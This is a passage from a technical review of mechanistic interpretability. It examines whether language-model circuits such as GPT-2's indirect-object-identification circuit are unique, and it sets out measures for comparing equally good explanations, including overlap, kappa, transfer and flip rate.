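The team found the same pattern in several kinds of grammatical agreement, such as completing "Margaret is describing" with "herself", and in completing the documentation of Python functions. Each task had two circuits with accuracies between 91% and 100%. The two circuits overlapped by 5% to 8% on the grammar tasks and by 11% on the Python task. Results in a second model, Pythia-160M, were similar, though its IOI circuits were only about 80% accurate.

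Other search methods were unstable too. ACDC visits the heads in each layer in an arbitrary order. When the team changed only this order, the circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in every circuit. EAP selected different edges when the team changed only the names in the sentences.

The circuits look more alike if we count components instead of edges. The least similar IOI pair shares 64% of its components, compared with about 54% expected by chance. Both figures are high because each circuit uses around 70% of all the components in the model. An engineer who can only overwrite whole heads and MLP blocks would therefore learn little from either circuit about where to intervene.

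### Why rivals might be common

The team also offers a theorem about when rivals must exist. It treats the model as locally linear, meaning that each edge shifts the logits by an amount that hardly depends on which other edges are present. It also assumes a decision margin, meaning that the top answer leads the next by at least γ on every prompt. Suppose two sets of edges with little overlap shift the logits by nearly the same total, and both circuits' logits differ from the full model's by less than γ/2. Then both circuits give the model's answer on every prompt. For example, if the lead is 3 and no logit moves by more than 1.4, the top answer can fall by at most 1.4 and its closest competitor can rise by at most 1.4, so the top answer still leads by at least 0.2.

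Showing that such sets exist is difficult, and the proof uses a counting argument. It divides the possible total shifts into small cells. If there are many more circuits than cells, some cell must contain two circuits with little overlap. But every extra logit on every extra prompt at least doubles the number of cells. The proof simplifies the network to one edge per head and one per MLP block, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and at most 2^156 circuits. If the analyst tracks the logits of both names, the argument therefore stops guaranteeing a rival before 78 sentences. Rivals may well exist beyond that point, because an edge probably has similar effects on similar sentences, but the counting argument does not prove it.

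A second gap is that two circuits in the same cell agree with each other but could both be wrong. The proof excludes this case by assuming that pruning changes the logits only slightly. So the theorem explains how rivals could arise, but the evidence that GPT-2 small has them comes from the search.

### Three edges that are hard to avoid

The team looked for the smallest working circuit within the 11 shared edges and found one with only three. It is a single chain from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the values of one attention head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. Running alone, it gets 86.7% of IOI sentences right. The team then removed these edges from the otherwise intact model:

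| Core edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The team concludes that none of the three edges is individually indispensable, and the second row supports this. The third row is at least as important for planning an intervention. Cutting any two of the three edges leaves the model preferring the wrong name more than two-thirds of the time, so each pair is a removal set. If every sufficient set must overlap every removal set, as in the derivation above, a sufficient set must contain at least two of these edges. Consistent with this, DiscoGP found no IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy when the team prohibited all three.

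The search did find accurate circuits without the three edges after the team split IOI into two sentence types. The answer is the first name in "Mary and John went out; John gave a drink to" and the second name in "John and Mary went out; John gave a drink to". The team takes this result as evidence that the three edges are indispensable only when the two types are treated as one task. But each type is easier on its own than in the mixture. If the answer is always the first name, a circuit can copy that name without checking which one is repeated.

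The model itself may also handle the two types differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite evidence that different IOI templates lead to systematically different circuits. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, circuits transferred between variants of the same task in fewer than half of the pairs tested.

The split also weakens the two-out-of-three rule. The test data contain equal numbers of the two types, so if the model without the three edges scores 31.2% overall, it must score 31.2% or less on at least one type. Yet the accurate circuit for that type contains none of the three edges, so removing them leaves that circuit intact, and other edges must be interfering with it. Because adding edges to a working circuit breaks it in this case, monotonicity fails, and the derivation no longer guarantees that every sufficient set contains two of the core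 edges.

In the completeness test, the team removed the 1,158-edge circuit from the model and accuracy fell to 46%. Removing the 1,289-edge circuit had almost the same effect. Each circuit is therefore a removal set as well as a sufficient set, because cutting all its edges disrupts the behaviour. But cutting two core edges is enough to disrupt it, so any circuit that includes the core is likely to pass the test, whatever its other edges do.

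### Whether the search finds circuits or builds them

Surprisingly, the attention head in the three-edge circuit is one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads that Wang and colleagues identified, which make the full model less likely to give the right answer.

The wiring suggests how the same head can produce the right answer alone. The three-edge circuit keeps the head's value input but cuts its query and key inputs, so its attention can no longer depend on the sentence and is probably spread evenly over all the words. The head then lowers a name's score each time the name appears. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the score for "John" falls further and the circuit answers "Mary". If this is right, the circuit solves the task by a method that the full model does not use.

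This is an example of a general objection to learned masks. With thousands of switches to set, a search might assemble a working network from parts that do something else in the model. Masks can produce working networks even from random weights, where training has put no circuit for them to find. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) showed that a mask over random weights can match the performance of a trained image classifier. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) showed that a masked translation network with trained word embeddings and otherwise random weights can reach 98% of the performance of a small trained transformer on one benchmark.

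The most direct evidence about circuit discovery comes from a post titled *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. It examines a pruning method from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which learns a mask over the nodes of small transformers whose weights are mostly zero. The post introduces a nonsense task in which the model should continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes, so the nonsense was only a little harder to produce.

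Some circuits for real tasks were misleading as well. In the pronoun circuit, an attention head that normally attends to the name attended evenly to every word, because the mask had removed its query and key nodes. The wiring of the three-edge circuit implies the same change. Other nodes changed meaning after pruning.

Another experiment tested whether such circuits generalize like the model. In a simplified IOI task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the gender of the first of two names. The training sentences always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Of 100 searches with different seeds, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used this second rule and failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability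 of 81% on those same-gender sentences, so it cannot have relied on that rule.

These experiments used small models and masks over nodes, so they do not show that the IOI circuits in GPT-2 small are artefacts. But a separate comparison gives reason to worry about DiscoGP itself. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) measured how far each method's circuit departs from the model's full distribution over next words, using KL divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical. On IOI, the circuit from DiscoGP, which here pruned weights as well as edges, scored 6.687, while the circuit from Edge Pruning, another method that learns a mask over edges, scored 0.169. Roughly, the model gives its likely next words about 800 times as much probability as DiscoGP's circuit does, and 1.2 times as much as Edge Pruning's does. DiscoGP's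 circuit still chose the correct name 93% of the time, and its average logit difference was 8.75, more than twice the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured in the full model. The rival circuits keep all the model's weights, so they could score differently.

Haider and colleagues suspect that zero ablation may lead the search to "simply learn a new solution" because it removes so much of the model's usual activity. Their method replaces discarded activations with values from a similar sentence that has a different answer, and penalizes departures from the model's output distribution. On IOI in Llama 3.2-1B, it selected much the same heads with five different seeds. This is encouraging, but they did not penalize reusing heads, so the result shows only that the search is stable when nothing pushes it toward different ones.

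Two controls would help settle the matter. The first is to run the same search on a model with random weights, as *Break It Down* (2023) did for masks used to find subnetworks in trained models. If a random GPT-2 also yielded several accurate IOI circuits, we would learn little from the circuits found in the trained one. The second, which a commenter on the post about sparse models proposed, is to test a circuit while ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the rest of the model. A circuit that works only because thousands of particular edges are missing would fail this test.

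### Matching more than the answer

Accuracy on IOI would be a weak criterion even without the problem of learned masks, because it measures only whether the correct name is more probable than the other one. A circuit can pass while getting everything else about the model's output wrong.

The team used Edge Pruning, introduced in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), to test how much this matters. Like DiscoGP, the method learns a mask, but it replaces removed edges with values from another input instead of zero. The team ran it with two losses, one for the task alone and one that requires the circuit to match the model's probabilities for every word in the vocabulary.

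| Task and loss | Lowest overlap between two circuits | Average edges | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, task only | 0.064 | 320 | 98.7% |
| IOI, full output | 0.340 | 499 | 97.0% |
| Python documentation, task only | 0.109 | 1,749 | 99.8% |
| Python documentation, full output | 0.344 | 3,428 | 88.3% |

The stricter loss therefore removes much of the disagreement. The team attributes this to the loss forcing every circuit to keep edges that maintain the general output and have little to do with the task. The larger circuits are consistent with this. But the stricter loss could also be excluding circuits that the mask has built, since those are unlikely to reproduce the model's probabilities for 50,000 words. Both effects probably contribute, and the experiment cannot separate them.

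Even under the stricter loss, the least similar circuits share only about a third of their combined edges. GPT-2 small therefore seems to have several acceptable IOI circuits, but under a criterion most auditors would want, they seem to differ less than the 4.1% figure suggests.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Researchers already knew that language models contain some redundancy, such as the backup heads that take over when the Name Mover Heads are ablated. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues described a more general version, the "Hydra effect", in which later layers compensate for the loss of an earlier one.

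The team argues that its rival circuits differ from backup heads because they are active while the model runs normally. A backup head starts to matter only after damage, so the intact model could still have a single main mechanism, but not if two circuits both operate all the time.

The tests do not establish this distinction. To show that a circuit is sufficient, the team sets every edge outside it to zero, which is a far larger intervention than removing a few heads. A circuit that relied on backup heads could pass, because the test would also remove the heads they replace. Removing a circuit from the intact model shows that some of its edges matter in normal operation, but the three core edges may account for most of the effect. Showing that both rivals are normally active would require measurements in the intact model, such as whether the edges carry the same information there as in the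 isolated circuit.

An engineer who wants to delete a behaviour that has two mechanisms has to disable both, whether the second was active all along or is a backup that starts up after the first is deleted. A backup may be undetectable in the intact model, so the engineer has to delete the first mechanism and then search again.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz avoids the problem of learned masks by testing every candidate in a small group. The experiment follows a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, which removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B and changed its answer to a question about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz wanted to know how many of the neurons must be removed to produce such a change, and whether removing different ones could also produce it.

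Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions and, for each model, kept the ones it could answer: 11 for Qwen3-1.7B, 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Overwriting the 12 neurons chosen for each question with their values from the first-step question made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 of the 32 cases, compared with none when 12 random neurons were overwritten.

The full group was rarely necessary. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Some other questions needed only one neuron. Among the cases where the full group changed the answer, there were two subsets with no neurons in common that could each change it in 3 of 10 for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma.

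Because these are removal sets, they show that an engineer could suppress "Scar" in more than one place, but they don't show that two circuits can each produce it.

The model's confidence seems to explain much of the variation. Disjoint subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the correct answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 cases where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data and calls the finding exploratory, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible. If the neurons' effects added up exactly, two disjoint subsets could each overturn the lead only when all 12 neurons together had more than twice the effect needed. The effects did add up approximately, and the median group had between 1.5 and 1.9 times the effect needed. A smaller lead makes it easier for two disjoint subsets to each overturn it, so the number of such subsets depends partly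 on how close the model was to giving the other answer.

An analyst can also find many alternatives in a group of neurons that has little to do with the content of the question. In Yavuz's experiment with capital cities, the 12 neurons passed the usual controls but showed no sign of carrying information about a particular capital. Their individual effects added up almost perfectly, and in 8 of the 10 questions, two disjoint subsets could each produce at least half of the group's effect. An analyst who counted these subsets as rival explanations of how the model recalls Paris would be counting ways to remove a nearly constant signal.

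The neurons that Yavuz chose for the two-step questions seem more specific. Their effect was much weaker on other questions, which suggests that they are tied to the questions they were chosen for. But overwriting them with values from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the correct answer's lead, so part of the effect is general disruption.

Testing all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons shows which ones are needed, but only within that group. Yavuz chose the neurons mainly for their individual effects, which could miss neurons that matter only in combination. Yavuz also intervened only at the last word of the prompt. A question with no disjoint subsets among its 12 neurons may still have some elsewhere in the model.

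## Measuring how far equally good explanations differ

When several circuits explain a model equally well, an engineer needs to know how much the choice between them matters. Two circuits that pass the same test may differ by one redundant edge, or they may share almost no edges, make mistakes on different inputs, and lead two auditors to opposite conclusions. Each of these differences needs its own measure, some of which come from the older work on models.

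### Comparing models

The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of a model class that is good enough to count. Semenova and colleagues defined it in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019):

Rashomon ratio = volume of the Rashomon set / volume of the whole class

For a finite class, the volume can be the number of models. The same calculation works for circuits. In the six-component toy network from Hadad and colleagues, 16 of the 64 subsets were faithful, a ratio of 0.25. Adding a seventh component that did nothing would double both numbers, to 32 of 128, so useless components don't inflate the ratio.

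The ratio depends on the class of models. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) reports that it fell for decision trees on 14 data sets as their depth increased from 1 to 7, presumably because deeper trees add many more bad models than good ones. Even when the ratio is low, there can be many good models, since 1% of Breiman's 140,000 equations is still 1,400, and the ratio doesn't show whether those models disagree.

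Marx and colleagues measure disagreement in two ways. Both start from a chosen model h0 and compare it with its rivals on n cases:

- ambiguity = (cases on which at least one rival disagrees with h0) / n
- discrepancy = (most cases on which any single rival disagrees with h0) / n

Discrepancy measures how many predictions could change if the developer swapped one model for another, and ambiguity measures how many people have a prediction that depends on the choice of model. In their toy example of four equally accurate classifiers, the discrepancy is 50%, but the ambiguity is 100% because every point gets a different prediction from at least one rival. For the reoffending data, the figures given earlier were a discrepancy of 17% and an ambiguity of 44%.

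Marx and colleagues also prove that discrepancy cannot exceed 2e + ε, where e is the chosen model's error rate and ε is the tolerance. With two possible labels, two models can disagree on a case only if one of them is wrong. The chosen model is wrong on a fraction e of cases, and a rival is wrong on at most e + ε. In the toy example, e is 25% and ε is zero, so the limit is 50%, which the four classifiers reach.

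A similar limit applies to circuits. If two circuits each differ from the full model on 1% of inputs, they can differ from each other on at most 2%. Two very faithful circuits must therefore agree on nearly all the inputs used to test them, and an analyst looking for important disagreements has to try other inputs.

Discrepancy and ambiguity don't always rise together. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), the data set with the highest discrepancy was not the one with the highest ambiguity, and both measures changed with the performance metric that defined the set of competing models. Ambiguity also differed widely between groups in ways that the averages didn't show. In predictions of rearrest, it was 39% for African American people, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people.

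Ambiguity and discrepancy compare final decisions, so they can exaggerate small differences in probability. If one model gives a default a probability of 49% and another 51%, their decisions conflict although the models almost agree. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, therefore compare the probabilities themselves. For one case x, they define

Rashomon capacity = 2^C, where C = max over P of ( min over q of the P-weighted average of KL(h(x) ‖ q) )

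Here h(x) is the set of probabilities that model h gives the possible classes, P assigns a weight to each model in the Rashomon set, and q is a single compromise forecast. For any given weights, the formula finds the q with the smallest weighted average distance from the models' forecasts, measured by KL divergence in bits. It then finds the weights that make this smallest distance as large as possible. The result is 1 if all the models give the same probabilities, and it equals the number of classes if, for every class, some model gives that class a probability of 1.

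With two classes and two models, the capacity behaves as follows:

| Probability of default from each model | Decisions at a 50% cut-off | Rashomon capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 49% and 51% | Conflict | 1.0002 |
| 55% and 95% | Agree | 1.13 |
| 10% and 90% | Conflict | 1.44 |
| 0% and 100% | Conflict | 2 |

The models in the second pair lead to the same decision, but their forecasts differ much more than those in the first pair. Hsu and Calmon prove that capturing all the variation for one case takes at most as many models as there are classes. A lender could therefore show an applicant the two most opposed forecasts instead of thousands.

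### Comparing the parts of two circuits

For circuits, the usual measure of structural similarity is the Jaccard overlap, J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A and B are the two sets of edges. It needs a baseline, because large circuits overlap even if someone picks their edges at random. Two random circuits with k edges each, from a model with E edges, share k²/E edges on average. Their overlap is then about

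J_chance = k / (2E − k)

In GPT-2 small, the overlap expected by chance is 0.3% for circuits of 200 edges, 8% for 5,000 and 33% for 16,000. An overlap of 10% would therefore be far above chance for circuits of 200 edges but below chance for circuits of 16,000. The least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 4.1%, about twice what chance would produce.

Jaccard overlap also penalizes differences in size. If a 100-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 1,000-edge circuit, their overlap is only 10%. An analyst should therefore also report *containment*, the share of the smaller circuit's edges that are also in the larger one.

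Random circuits are an easy baseline to beat, because any search that responds to the model at all will favour some edges over others. Repeating the search with the same settings on new inputs of the same kind gives a more informative baseline. If circuits for two kinds of input overlap as much as circuits from these repeated searches do, the comparison gives no evidence that the two kinds use different parts of the model.

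### Comparing what two circuits do

Functional comparisons measure how similarly two circuits behave. The simplest is *per-example agreement*, the share of inputs on which both circuits are right or both are wrong. Agreement can be high by chance. If two circuits are each right on 90% of inputs and their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81% of inputs and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%.

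*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two circuits' mistakes were unrelated. In the example p_e is 0.82. An observed agreement of 0.82 gives a kappa of 0, and an agreement of 0.90 gives 0.44. A kappa of 1 means that the circuits are right and wrong on exactly the same inputs.

Kappa can mislead in the other direction when both circuits are nearly perfect. If each makes 10 mistakes on 1,000 inputs, with none in common, they agree on 98% of the inputs, but kappa is about −0.01 because it depends almost entirely on the 20 inputs where one circuit is wrong. Those inputs may matter to an auditor who cares about rare failures, but probably not to someone who only wants to summarize normal behaviour. It therefore makes sense to report the agreement rate, kappa and each circuit's accuracy.

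*Transfer* tests circuits on inputs they were not chosen for. The analyst finds one circuit on inputs of type A and another on inputs of type B, then runs each on the other's inputs. If each does about as well as the circuit found on those inputs, the two are interchangeable on both types, even if they overlap very little. If one does badly, it lacks something that the other type of input needs. The test should run in both directions, because a large circuit may handle a small one's inputs by containing most of the small circuit.

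### Comparing conclusions

People who use an explanation often rely on a short statement drawn from the circuit, such as "the early layers determine the output". Two different circuits can support the same statement, but even a small difference between circuits can change the statement if it crosses the boundary between one statement and another.

Let a *specification* be one complete combination of the choices an analyst makes, such as the search method, the ablation, the metric and the size limit. Suppose N specifications each lead to a conclusion, and n_c of them lead to conclusion c. *Explanation Multiplicity*, which applies these measures to regulatory claims, defines the *flip rate* as the probability that two different specifications lead to different conclusions:

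F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The *modal share* is the fraction of specifications that give the most common conclusion. Suppose 100 specifications give three conclusions 50, 30 and 20 times. The modal share is 0.50, and the flip rate is 1 − (50 × 49 + 30 × 29 + 20 × 19)/(100 × 99) = 0.63. Two analysts who picked different specifications at random would therefore disagree about 63% of the time.

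The maximum flip rate depends on the number of possible conclusions, k. The rate is highest when all k conclusions are equally common. Two random specifications then agree about 1/k of the time, so the maximum is about 1 − 1/k, or 0.50 for two conclusions, 0.67 for three and 0.89 for nine. With a finite number of specifications, the maximum is slightly higher, for example 0.673 for three conclusions and 100 specifications. A flip rate of 0.63 is therefore close to the maximum for three conclusions but moderate for nine.

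An analyst can therefore lower the flip rate by making the conclusions vaguer. If the second and third conclusions in the example both point to the late layers and differ only in the number of heads, leaving out that number merges them. The split becomes 50 to 50 and the flip rate falls to 0.51, even though the circuits are the same.

The modal share is easier to explain to a regulator, but it doesn't show how the other specifications divide. If 50 specifications agreed and the other 50 each led to its own conclusion, the modal share would still be 0.50, but the flip rate would be 0.75. Both numbers also depend on which specifications the analyst includes. Adding ten minor variants of one method gives that method more weight, even if nobody thinks the method deserves it.

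### Circuits that look different but work alike

Bayat Makou and colleagues used several of these measures to test whether circuits that look different also work differently. Their main task was copying. After a sequence such as "A B C D ... A B C", where each letter stands for a word, the model should continue with "D". They could vary the words without changing the task. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data, with 703 words of matched lengths in each. A control condition used words from all four bands.

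They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model they ran three searches per condition, each on newly generated sequences, which produced 75 circuits.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
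| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable. An analyst could easily take this as evidence that models process rare and common words differently. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits found on the two rarer bands also got 92.1% of sequences right on the two more common bands, while circuits found on the more common bands got only 71.7% right on the rarer ones.

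But the gap between bands is tiny compared with the variation within them. In the largest model, two searches on the same band overlapped by only 0.385, so most of the structural difference is unrelated to word frequency. That overlap is still far above the roughly 0.014 expected by chance.

To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with a *universal core*, the edges that ACDC selected in all five conditions. They then added the edges specific to one band and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others. *Transfer efficiency* is the average gain on the other conditions divided by the gain on the band itself. It would be near 100% if the added edges helped with any words, and much lower if they helped only with words of one frequency. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, while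 the same number of random edges raised it by only 0.010.

These gains equal the full difference between the core and a complete circuit, so the added edges probably included everything outside the core. Edges that ACDC found in only one condition contributed almost nothing. A core of edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The stricter universal core recovered 67% in the 160-million-parameter model and only 14% in the largest. The edges common to every circuit may therefore be few and perform badly even when the circuits share a mechanism. This is another reason to doubt that the small number of edges common to all 20 IOI circuits shows that they lack a shared mechanism.

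Bayat Makou and colleagues also copied the residual stream at the last position from a sequence in one band into a sequence in another. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, the output then followed the copied answer at least 94% of the time, almost as often as when both sequences came from the same band. But copying worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in one model, where the model has probably already found the answer. The experiment therefore shows that the models represent the answer in the same way for rare and common words, but it is weaker evidence about how they find it.

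They call this pattern *phantom specialization*. A small real difference remains possible, because circuits did 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points better on their own band in the main test. This advantage was not significant with zero or mean ablation, but zero ablation also reduced the larger models to near-chance performance, which would hide a small advantage. A second task, subject-verb agreement, gave similar results, with transfer efficiencies of 94% to 99% and a significant own-band advantage in only one of the five models.

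### Why low overlap is weak evidence of different mechanisms

Redundancy explains how circuits can share few edges and still compute the same thing. Suppose three attention heads all copy the same word to the output, and any one of them is enough. If one search keeps the first head and another keeps the second, the two circuits share no edges, but both copy the word by the same method. The edges on which searches differ seem to be borderline. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked edges with a separate method, most of the edges found in only one band fell at or below the cut-off for inclusion.

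Explanations with high structural overlap can also describe different mechanisms. In the XOR network described earlier, the same set of neurons fitted two different logic gates, so the two explanations had a structural overlap of 100%.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used a positive control, a case where they knew that the mechanisms differed, to check whether the transfer test always finds circuits interchangeable. They trained ten small transformers on a task whose first token indicated which of two rules to follow. One rule required copying a token from the prompt, and the other required ignoring the prompt and answering from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads damaged only the copying, and ablating MLP blocks damaged only the memorized answers.

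The same procedure found the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. Their transfer efficiency was −6%, so the edges specific to one rule were slightly harmful under the other. This is good evidence that the test can detect separate mechanisms, but these two used almost entirely different types of component. Mechanisms that shared most of their parts would be harder to tell apart.

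Results also depend on the level of detail in the test. Many studies use *source-level* evaluation, which keeps all the outgoing connections of any component that supplies at least one edge to the circuit. *Edge-level* evaluation keeps only the selected edges. An attention head in an early layer may have hundreds of outgoing connections, so source-level evaluation can restore many that the search removed. It inflated the universal core's accuracy from about 12% to about 97% in the largest Pythia model, and by 22 percentage points in the smallest. Under source-level evaluation, almost any rough selection of components can look like a complete explanation, and an analyst cannot see which edges matter.

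### How much depends on the sample

Some differences between circuits come from which sentences are in the sample. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats circuit discovery like a survey. The analyst wants to know the average effect of patching an edge over all inputs of one kind, but can only estimate it from a sample. A selection rule then turns the estimated averages into a list of edges.

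In GPT-2 small, an edge's effect, computed by exact patching, typically varied between inputs with a standard deviation of about half its average. With the faster EAP estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. Averaging over many inputs reduces this variation. If the standard deviation equals the average, a sample of 100 sentences estimates the average with a standard error of 10%. But a selection rule either keeps or drops each edge, so an edge within about 10% of the cut-off could be kept with one sample and dropped with another.

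Méloux and colleagues measured the consequences with a *bootstrap*. They drew 100 new data sets from the original one, allowing repeats, and ran the whole search on each. Across three tasks and three models, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.561. The average was 0.790 for newly generated data and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. Surprisingly, resampling the same data changed the circuits most. One possible reason is that a bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original inputs and repeats others. The paraphrasing average also covers only two of the three tasks.

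Many of these circuits were not good explanations. Under the bootstrap, they gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs on average. Disagreement between circuits that don't reproduce the model's answers is a problem for the search method, but it does not show that a model has several good explanations.

The same caution applies to the comparison of seven settings in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On IOI, the lowest overlap with the most typical circuit was 0.071, but the circuits had only 3 to 12 edges each, so this means one shared edge out of 14. All seven circuits also differed from the model on at least 69% of inputs. The results are more informative on another task, continuing a sentence with a later year than the one it mentions. Six of the seven settings gave circuits with about 20% error, and one of these had an overlap of only 0.086 with the most typical circuit. These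 circuits look more like real competing explanations, though 20% error is a loose standard.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. This seems a reasonable minimum for someone who needs to know which edges to change, but it would be too strict for someone who only wants to know the algorithm. In all five Pythia models, circuits found on different samples from the same frequency band overlapped by less than 0.8, yet a circuit found on one sample did about as well on another from that band as on the original.

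### How much depends on the analyst

Other differences come from how the test is defined. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), which predates most of the work above, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders compared the methods of seven well-known studies and found that no two were the same. They then retested the 26-head IOI circuit, which had recovered 87% of the model's logit difference in the original study. The score fell when they replaced activations with values from another sentence instead of an average, and when they ablated at every position in the sentence instead of only the positions outside the circuit's description. It rose when they ablated edges instead of whole heads, in one version to well over 100%.

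The circuit's score also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit recovers 100%. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The original study averaged first, and the IOI circuit's score was substantially higher when Miller and colleagues computed the percentages first. They also found that the score varied widely between sentences, so a good average partly reflected large errors in opposite directions.

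They argue that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the analyst chooses an ablation and a metric. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its mechanism is not in doubt. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so a circuit must include the edge to pass the test. Replacing the edge's value with one from another input preserves the information, so the circuit can leave the edge out. The two circuits differ because the two tests measure different things, even though the transformer has only one mechanism.

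### Separating noise, choices and real alternatives

A single overlap or flip rate combines all these causes. To separate them, an analyst has to vary one thing at a time:

| Cause of the difference | What to vary | What to keep fixed | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | The sample of inputs | Every setting | Overlap between repeated searches, and whether it rises with more data |
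| Analyst's choices | One setting | The inputs and the other settings | How far the flip rate falls when everyone uses the same setting |
| Real alternatives | The search's starting point, or a penalty for reusing edges | The inputs, the settings and the pass mark | Overlap, agreement and transfer between circuits that all pass on new data |

Quadrupling the number of inputs halves the standard error of each edge's score, so sampling noise should push fewer edges across the cut-off. If the overlap stays low however much data the analyst adds, sampling noise is not the main cause.

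For the analyst's choices, *Explanation Multiplicity* gives a version of the flip rate that compares only specifications with the same value of some setting:

F_within = 1 − Σ_g Σ_c n_gc(n_gc − 1) / Σ_g n_g(n_g − 1)

Here g is a value of the setting, n_g is the number of specifications that use it, and n_gc is the number of those that lead to conclusion c. In the example with 100 specifications, suppose the 50 that gave the first conclusion all used zero ablation and the other 50 used mean ablation. The top sum is still 3,700, but the bottom sum is now 2 × 50 × 49 = 4,900. The flip rate is 0.24 within groups and 0.63 overall, so most of the disagreement came from the choice of ablation.

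An analyst can then run the circuits from each setting through the other setting's test. If the circuits pass both tests, they are competing explanations by either standard. If each passes only its own setting's test, they are probably answers to different questions, as in the compiled transformer, and the analyst needs to decide which question matters.

The best evidence of real alternatives is differences that remain among circuits that all pass the same fixed test on plenty of new data. Even then, the model may contain several independent mechanisms, or just one that several lists of edges describe equally well. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that their results support the single-mechanism explanation and are only consistent with there being several. Distinguishing the two would require ablating several circuits in the full model, separately and together. If the behaviour survives ablating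 either circuit alone but not both, each can probably produce the behaviour without the other.

### Why a search gives only a lower bound

If a search finds five circuits that pass and really differ, the model has at least five explanations. It may have many more, because a search reaches only some of the candidates. Apicella and colleagues make the same point about the near-best networks they collected by training 100 at a time, which are only the ones their training procedure could reach.

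Marx and colleagues avoid sampling when they compute ambiguity for linear classifiers. For each person in the data, they find the most accurate classifier that gives that person the opposite prediction, then check whether it is accurate enough to count as a rival. An optimization program finds the exact answer or, if it runs out of time, gives upper and lower limits. Nobody has a comparable method for the circuits of a large language model.

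Ambiguity, discrepancy and Rashomon capacity cannot fall as the analyst finds more rivals, so values from an incomplete search are lower bounds too. Average overlap, flip rate and modal share can rise or fall. For example, a new circuit may raise the average overlap if it is very similar to the existing ones, or lower it if it is very different. Values of these three measures describe the circuits or specifications in the study and may be too high or too low for the full set.

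The number of repeated results gives a rough idea of how much a search has missed. Suppose 20 independent searches return 20 different circuits. If the search could find only 70 circuits in the model, all equally likely, the chance of no repeats would be about 5%. The chance would be even lower if some circuits were more likely than others, so there are probably more than 70. This estimate works only if the analyst first groups circuits that differ in trivial ways, since otherwise one borderline edge could make a repeat look like a new circuit.

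Even if every search finds the same circuit, an equally good rival may exist. If each search had a 3% chance of finding a particular rival, 100 searches would still miss it about 5% of the time. More searches won't help if the method cannot detect the rival, for example because it examines only attention heads and the rival consists of MLP neurons.

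## Checking whether features and directions are unique

The circuits described so far consist of attention heads, MLP blocks, neurons and edges, which are parts of the model's architecture. These parts don't always correspond to concepts. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a model may represent one concept as a *direction*, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons. Analysts therefore also search for directions, or train a second network to produce a list of them.

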